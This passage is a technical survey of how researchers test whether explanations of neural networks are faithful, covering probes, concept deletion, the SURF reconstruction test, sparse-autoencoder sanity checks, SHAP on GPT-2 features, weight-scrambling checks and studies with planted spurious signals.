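Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each patch. For example, one patch might be 0.7 times the first concept plus 0.2 times the second. CRAFT repeats the factorization at other layers to split concepts into sub-concepts. It scores each concept by how much the output varies when the amount of that concept varies.

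The network doesn't compute its answer from these concepts, so methods like CRAFT have to approximate how important each one is to the output, as Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT*.

### Reading a concept and using it

If a classifier trained on a network's activity, called a probe, can predict whether a photograph contains snow, then the activity contains information about snow, but the network may not use it. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the network doesn't use the concept at all. They also cite experiments in which probes accurately recovered linguistic information from randomised representations.

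Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, $h_1$ for snow and $h_2$ for a long muzzle, and the "wolf" score is $2h_2$. A probe can detect snow perfectly from $h_1$, but setting $h_1$ to 0 doesn't change the score.

*Amnesic Probing* (2021) tests whether a model uses a concept by removing information about it and checking whether the model's predictions change. The removal method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats the process with new classifiers. In the example, deleting $h_1$ would correctly show that the network doesn't use snow.

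The test becomes less reliable if the concepts occur together. Suppose most of the snow photographs also contain wolves. The classifier may then learn the direction $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which is partly snow and partly muzzle. For a photograph with $h = (1, 1)$:

1. The "wolf" score is 2.
2. The sensitivity is $(0, 2) \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = 1.2$, so TCAV counts snow as evidence for "wolf".
3. The amount of $v$ in the activity is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The sensitivity therefore predicts that removing it will lower the score by $1.2 \times 1.4 = 1.68$.
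4. Removing it leaves $h - 1.4v = (-0.12, 0.16)$ and a score of 0.32. The score has fallen by exactly 1.68.

The attribution passes the ablation test, yet the network doesn't use snow. The score and the test are both right about the direction $v$, but labelling it "snow" is a mistake. Madsen and colleagues similarly distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns the variable inside the model, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its description. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also contains hidden information about gender. The attribution can correctly predict the effect of editing the variable, even though the label is incomplete.

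Deleting a concept's direction can't show whether the direction represents the concept it is named after. Checking this requires changing the concept in the input or planting a signal with a known effect in the training data.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) changed concepts in the input by having crowdworkers edit 2,299 real restaurant reviews. For each edit, the crowdworkers changed what the review said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and tried to keep everything else the same. A review that praised the lobster might be edited to call it terrible or not mention it. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people checked each text, and in 99 per cent of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

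The edited reviews are natural text, so they are less likely than a grey square or a deleted direction to change a model's output just by being unusual. But workers often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect, so an edit doesn't always isolate that aspect.

For a model $N$ that predicts the star rating, the effect of changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ is

$$N(x^{c'}) - N(x^{c})$$

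where the two reviews differ only in that concept. Abraham and colleagues asked each explanation method to estimate this effect from the original review and averaged the distance between the estimates and the real effects. They used three distances, because an estimate can have the right direction and the wrong size. If the probabilities of two ratings really change by −0.3 and +0.3 and a method estimates −0.1 and +0.1, the error in direction is zero but the estimated effect is only a third of the true size.

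A BERT model fine-tuned on 1,755 of the reviews weighed some aspects differently from the people who rated the texts. Changing the service in a review from bad to good raised the model's rating by 1.42 stars on average and the human rating by 0.98. For food, the figures were 1.90 and 1.84. An explanation of the model based on common sense about restaurants would therefore have been roughly right about food but wrong about service.

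The main comparison covered TCAV, INLP, four other methods and a simple baseline. To estimate how changing the food in a review to bad would affect the model's output, the baseline finds a different real review that appears to describe bad food and to match the original in every other aspect. It then subtracts the model's output for the original from its output for that review. The baseline gave the best estimates of both the direction and the size of the effects. INLP tied with it on direction alone, and most of the other methods did worse than the baseline on every distance measure.

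This is a poor result for the explanation methods, but the comparison was uneven. The baseline used the intended edit and the review's other aspects, which a separate model supplied. TCAV, as Abraham and colleagues adapted it, used neither, so it gave the same estimate whether the edit made the food good or left it out of the review. The baseline also runs the model on a comparable review, while TCAV extrapolates from a gradient. A method could do worse than this baseline and still do much better than random guessing. Running the model on a suitable example may therefore be a better way to estimate a concept's effect than reading a score from the model's internal activity.

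### How researchers have deleted concepts

Most methods for discovering concepts in image classifiers come with their own deletion test. Kumar and Ahuja found that these tests all differed and that nobody had compared them.

| Method | What is altered | How a concept is deleted | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Inpainting | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masking, so that the network ignores the region | Accuracy |
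| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Network weights | Set to zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Amount of the concept | Set to zero | Class score |

MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD combines this with a separate model that divides images into objects. CDISCO finds its directions with a standard matrix decomposition.

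Kumar and Ahuja reject all these tests for two reasons. First, they argue that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting the others. Setting its amount to zero may not do so, as the mixed direction $v$ showed. Second, they raise the familiar objection about unusual inputs and extend it to unusual internal activity.

This objection is strong for grey pixels but weaker for deletions just before the network's final layer. That layer is linear, as with Steerling-8B's concept layer, so removing a given amount of a direction always changes a class score by the same amount, however unusual the activations are. It is still difficult to delete only the intended concept.

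### A test without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test called SURF, which removes nothing and asks whether the explanation is enough to reconstruct the network's output. If an explanation says that a photograph contains certain amounts of certain concepts and that each has a certain importance, a reader would naturally multiply and add. SURF does the same for every class $i$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P_{i,k}(h)$$

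Here $P_{i,k}(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the activity, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance to class $i$. If snow has an amount of 2 and an importance of 0.5, and the muzzle has an amount of 1 and an importance of 3, the reconstructed "wolf" score is 4. SURF compares these scores with the network's real ones in two ways. It takes the average absolute error over all classes, and it converts the scores into probabilities and calculates

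$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

which is the share of the probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes.

To check the test, they used explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They started with a perfect explanation of the final layer, which uses the layer's own weights as concepts and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. The table shows the share of misplaced probability for a ResNet-50 they fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of photographs in 101 classes. The other two rows are earlier reconstruction tests, introduced with the methods ICE and ConceptSHAP.

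| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's test doesn't use the concept importances, so it can't detect that they are random. On ConceptSHAP's test, the completely random explanation scored best. That test trains a small network with a million weights to reconstruct the activations from the concepts, and the network can apparently make good predictions even from random directions.

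SURF was the only test that ranked the three explanations correctly, but the setup made this easy. SURF's formula has the same form as the network's final layer, so the perfect explanation was bound to score zero.

### Seven methods compared with random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. One of the methods was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to represent the model's activations using only a few of its many features at a time. The last row repeats the result for random concepts and importances, which used one concept per class.

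| Method | Average error in class scores | Misplaced probability | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods reconstructed the class scores no better than random concepts did. Even the SAE put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and more than half on another architecture, VGG11. With more concepts per class, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while several other methods hardly improved or got worse.

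The SAE did better on the task of estimating a person's age from a photograph. Its reconstruction differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, which was less than the network's own average error of 5.14 years.

These results matter for Adebayo's claim because they don't depend on deletion. SURF also finds that many post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, and the objection that ablation tests produce unfamiliar inputs doesn't apply to it.

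However, SURF penalises errors that may not matter to users. It treats importances as amounts of class score, but CRAFT's importances measure how much the output varies, so the two are in different units. An explanation could rank every concept correctly and still have a large error because its numbers are too small. This probably happened in the check with random importances, where the reconstruction picked the same top class as the network 97.5 per cent of the time but misplaced 86 per cent of the probability. The average error also covers all 101 classes, so it depends almost entirely on classes other than the predicted one. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from photographs of that class, which Kumar and Ahuja give as one reason for the large errors. This matters less to someone who only wants to know why a wolf photograph was labelled "wolf".

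Passing SURF wouldn't guarantee agreement with ablation either. Suppose the "wolf" score is twice the amount of snow, and every photograph contains as much pale light as snow. An explanation that gives pale light an importance of 2 and snow an importance of 0 reconstructs every score perfectly, but wrongly implies that removing the snow would not change the score.

SURF also covers only the final layer, where a linear formula can be exact, so earlier layers need another test. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran deletion tests at several depths of their own image classifiers, which are designed to compute their answers from SAE features. They deleted features in order of importance, ranking them either by the contributions built into the model or by post-hoc scores such as gradients and the variance-based scores that CRAFT uses. Deleting features in the order given by the built-in contributions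 lowered the class score much faster, especially in earlier layers. Since the model and the concepts were the same each time, the difference came from the importance scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the post-hoc scores would beat a random order, and it provides little evidence about ordinary networks, which have no built-in contributions to compare with.

### Sparse autoencoders and random features

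SAEs have become a popular way to find concepts in language models. An SAE approximates the activity $x$ at one layer as

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

where each $d_j$ is a feature's direction and only a few of the amounts $z_j$ are above zero. An encoder calculates the amounts, and the directions form the decoder. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing the activity from few features, in the hope that these features are the ones the model uses.

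In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the true features in artificial data. They generated lists of 100 numbers by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

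Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B (about 2 and 8 billion weights) and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. Most of the published detail is about Gemma, for which each SAE had 73,728 features. The first row of the table is for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs. Higher is better, and a dash marks results given only in charts.

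| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

To test interpretability, one language model described a feature from examples, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. In the editing test, the experimenter replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit made the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city, such as which language people speak there.

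The most damaging result is for detecting concepts, where features with random directions did as well as trained ones. This is perhaps because there are tens of thousands of features, so almost any concept will match some of them by chance. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that training has found anything.

The other results are less damaging than the headline that random baselines match trained SAEs. The version that comes close on reconstruction and editing isn't really random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could turn each one into

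$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. The learned part is large. A feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that its starting value missed completely, whereas two random directions in Gemma's activity, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With directions or encoders that were fully random, SAEs did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

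Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The SAE was also the most faithful method on most measures in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark. But Madsen and colleagues mention another reason for caution. SAEs trained from different random starts find different sets of features, so two analysts could explain the same output of the same model with different concepts.

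None of these tests measures whether the importance assigned to an SAE feature predicts the effect of removing it. The editing test comes closest, but it chooses which features to swap by training rather than with an attribution method.

### Do attributions to SAE features predict their effects?

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested such importance scores directly, using an SAE with 32,768 features at the seventh layer of GPT-2 small. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The neural probe used only 116 of the features, chosen partly because they were active often enough, and was right 73.5 per cent of the time.

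They applied SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input to the probes and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. To measure a feature's actual effect, they increased it at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

For the neural probe, the three methods' rankings of the 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but much more weakly with the measured effects.

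| Probe and score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural probe, gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the scores contain a little information about which features matter. A correlation of 0.28 means the ranking puts roughly 59 per cent of pairs in the right order. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction.

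The near-zero correlations with direction may have a simpler cause than unfaithfulness. For the linear probe, all three methods give feature $j$ the average score

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - b_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences and $b_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages differ mainly by chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.31 and 0.29, the score is +0.04. A different background sample with an average of 0.33 would give −0.04. The sign of the averaged score is therefore close to arbitrary, while the sign of $w_j$ isn't, which could explain why the weights alone did better.

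Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effects of removing features from 100 sentences, counting only features that were active. The average correlations were still low. They were 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural probe.

They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. An analyst who relies on these scores may therefore miss the effect of something absent from the text.

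Agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an ablation test. The three methods all explained the same probe, so they could agree about the probe and all be wrong about GPT-2. This also limits what the experiment shows about SHAP. The probe learned to read sentiment from the features, while the interventions measured how GPT-2 uses those features to predict the next word. SHAP describes the linear probe exactly, so the low correlations for that probe may only mean that it is a poor stand-in for GPT-2. Applying SHAP to GPT-2's relative scores for "wonderful" and "awful" would be a fairer test, because the attributions and the interventions would then concern the same output.

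## Checks with a known answer

Any removal can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting up a case where they already know part of the right answer, as Shah and colleagues did with BlockMNIST and Kumar and Ahuja did with random concepts. If explanations that fail ablation tests also fail these checks, the failures are less likely to be artefacts of the removals.

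### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain what the original network learned. They started at the output layer and worked towards the input, randomizing more of the network at each step. Their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, took 17 steps.

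The gradient and Grad-CAM methods passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps looked the same however much of the network was randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by the Grad-CAM maps, failed for the same reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the 2018 code had exaggerated this result by keeping both methods' maps identical when early layers were randomized. In their own runs, though, guided backpropagation maps still didn't change when they randomized the last layer.

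Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. In their explanations of a bird photograph, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the scores kept a similar ranking by absolute value. When the ranking included the scores' signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop for integrated gradients.

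The outline survives because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, which scrambling doesn't affect. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.1 and both have a gradient of 1, so their scores are 0.9 and 0.1. If scrambling changes the gradients to −1 and 1, the scores become −0.9 and 0.1. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score looks the same as before, although the network now responds to the brighter pixel in the opposite way.

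### Why some methods ignore the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same problem as in guided backpropagation in deep Taylor decomposition, common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and several other methods that change the rule for passing scores backwards through a network. They proved why it occurs in the methods that pass back only positive contributions.

Such a method multiplies one matrix per layer, and the resulting heatmap is

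$$r = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_k$$

where $v_k$ selects the class to be explained and every entry of every $Z_l$ is zero or positive. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of numbers. The heatmap is then $c\,(\gamma^\top v_k)$. Changing the class changes only the number in brackets, which makes the whole map brighter or dimmer, and the usual rescaling of heatmaps hides even that.

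Suppose each layer has two units and passes 70 per cent of a unit's score to the unit directly below it and 30 per cent to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two explanations are nearly identical. Negative contributions can prevent this. If each layer instead passes 1.5 times a unit's score to the unit directly below it and −0.5 times the score to the other, the difference between the two explanations doubles at every layer.

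Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how closely explanations converge in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most methods, two random starting points led to almost the same map. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores affect each other, passed, but it failed when the researchers removed that interaction, as the theory predicts. The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU operations keep it from being a simple product of matrices.

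This is strong evidence that the methods that fail are unfaithful, because the last layer determines which class the network chooses. It doesn't apply to gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP. Sixt and colleagues also point out that ROAR cannot detect the problem, because integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both do worse than random on ROAR, but only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers.

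### What passing and failing mean

Passing the check doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A perfect ranking would also pass if it were reversed, and even noise can pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that heatmaps of unrelated random numbers score nearly as well as possible, because two such maps have almost nothing in common. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother explanations. Some researchers still read too much into a pass. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a new interpretable image classifier, takes a large change after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

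A method can also look worse than it is. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals because some connections skip that layer. A faithful explanation should therefore stay similar too. Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If one group of units in those layers is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights above them will give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3 per cent of the time. The same regions of the photograph therefore tend to dominate before and after scrambling.

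Binder and colleagues also found that the scrambling check conflicts with ablation. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 highest-scored patches one after another. The scrambling check favours the gradient and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat them in this blurring test. A method that traces edges may do well in such a test without reflecting what the network learned. Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling check only to decide whether an explanation depends on the weights at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

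The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so heatmaps of a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' result, since training also changes the early layers, which a heatmap can reflect even if it ignores the last layer.

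A faithful explanation must therefore change if scrambling alters the effects of removing features, but otherwise it need not. When scrambling does alter those effects, passing the check is a necessary but fairly weak condition for faithfulness.

### Planting a shortcut

A stronger check uses a network for which researchers know what the explanation should highlight. In a 2022 study of unknown spurious correlations, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a signal they had planted in the images. They then used these networks to test feature attributions, concept attributions and training-point rankings. The images were photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and X-rays of hands, from which the network estimated an age group. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared only in the training images of one class.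 In the hand X-rays, that class was children before puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the marked class $j$ and calculated

$$\Pr(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{prediction was not } j \text{ without it})$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85. A clean network had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Adding a signal is an intervention on the input, so the study isn't completely independent of ablation. However, the spurious network was trained on inputs with the signal, so the changed inputs aren't unfamiliar to it.

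They then asked whether an explanation reveals a signal the user already suspects, whether it raises a false alarm about a clean network, and whether it warns of the signal when the user has only images without it. For heatmaps, they answered these questions with SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

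The table shows how closely heatmaps of images with a tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, clean network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

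All four methods could reveal a tag to a user looking for one, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not rely on it. For the dogs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the *clean* network than for the spurious one. The clean-network figures may be somewhat inflated, because the ideal map is blank apart from the tag and any mostly blank heatmap will resemble it. Still, a user could hardly tell from such maps which network relied on the tag. Like the ablation results, this suggests that these heatmaps are poor guides to what a network uses. The methods did even worse with blurred backgrounds, where similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 for spurious networks.

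When the images had no tag, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for spurious and clean networks, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods' maps differed more, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But a user normally has no clean network to compare with, and two clean networks might also produce different maps. A method that gives no warning here could still be faithful, because a faithful explanation of a prediction doesn't have to highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

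### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues tested concept attributions by using TCAV with the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. With only these concepts, the scores for spurious and clean networks did not differ significantly. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on it, but it did not detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. Searching for concepts automatically might help with an unsuspected signal, but the image segmentation used by ACE isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

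The training-point rankings depended on the choice of test image. When a spurious network was given a test image containing the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. A user who didn't suspect the signal would have no reason to choose such an image. A common measure of ranking quality, the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image, improved for spurious networks, which could give users false confidence.

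These rankings are weak evidence about influence functions for large networks. Adebayo and colleagues computed the rankings on linear models trained to imitate the original networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the originals. Influence functions are much more accurate for linear models, and two models with similar outputs may have learned from different examples.

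The planted signals also make the study less representative. Each network depended on a single signal so strongly that the signal changed at least 85 per cent of the relevant predictions. An ordinary network may combine many weak cues, and nobody knows the right explanation for its predictions. Although missing a strong, visible shortcut is a serious failure, a method that finds one may still be unable to explain ordinary predictions.

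### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
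|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV may still have helped a little, since their users gave the spurious classifier a lower median rating than the clean one, while people without explanations rated both at 4. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both classifiers to 3, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the classifiers apart.

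People can overlook or misunderstand a faithful explanation, so these ratings add little to the case for unfaithfulness.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the conclusion about unknown signals. They trained a second network to classify explanations as coming from a spurious or a clean model. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models of each kind, then trained the second network on 70 of each and tested it on the other 30. An explanation method's score is the second network's accuracy, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

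The table shows the range of accuracies across the three signals on two collections of computer-generated shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training-point ranking (a version of TracIn) | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts read from the model's activity | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The conflict is clearest for images without the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues adapted the earlier study's measure and, on dSprites with the square, found a similarity of 0.991 between the training-point rankings from spurious and clean models. A user relying on that measure would get no warning. Yet the second network correctly identified a model as spurious or clean 94 per cent of the time for images from the marked class and 86 per cent for other images. The explanations evidently contained information that the similarity measure did not capture.

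Cardozo and colleagues also found that SSIM barely distinguished perfect heatmaps from pure noise, with similarities to the correct answer of 1.000 and 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had reported almost no similarity between random images. SSIM contains constants that push the result towards 1 when the values in both maps vary little, so the results may differ because the maps were scaled differently. Whatever the cause, SSIM values from the two studies aren't comparable.

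The two studies agree more about people. Cardozo and colleagues say that users often can't see the information their second network found, which fits the poor ratings from users without a warning. The second network also had an advantage over those users, because it had learned from 70 spurious models with exactly the same planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues could have tested detection of an unknown signal by training the network on models that rely on squares and testing it on models that rely on stripes.

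High accuracy doesn't show that the explanations were faithful either. On 3dshapes, the second network was almost always right about heatmaps even when the images had no planted signal and came from unrelated classes. It may have recognised a side effect of training on spurious data, unrelated to which pixels mattered to the prediction.
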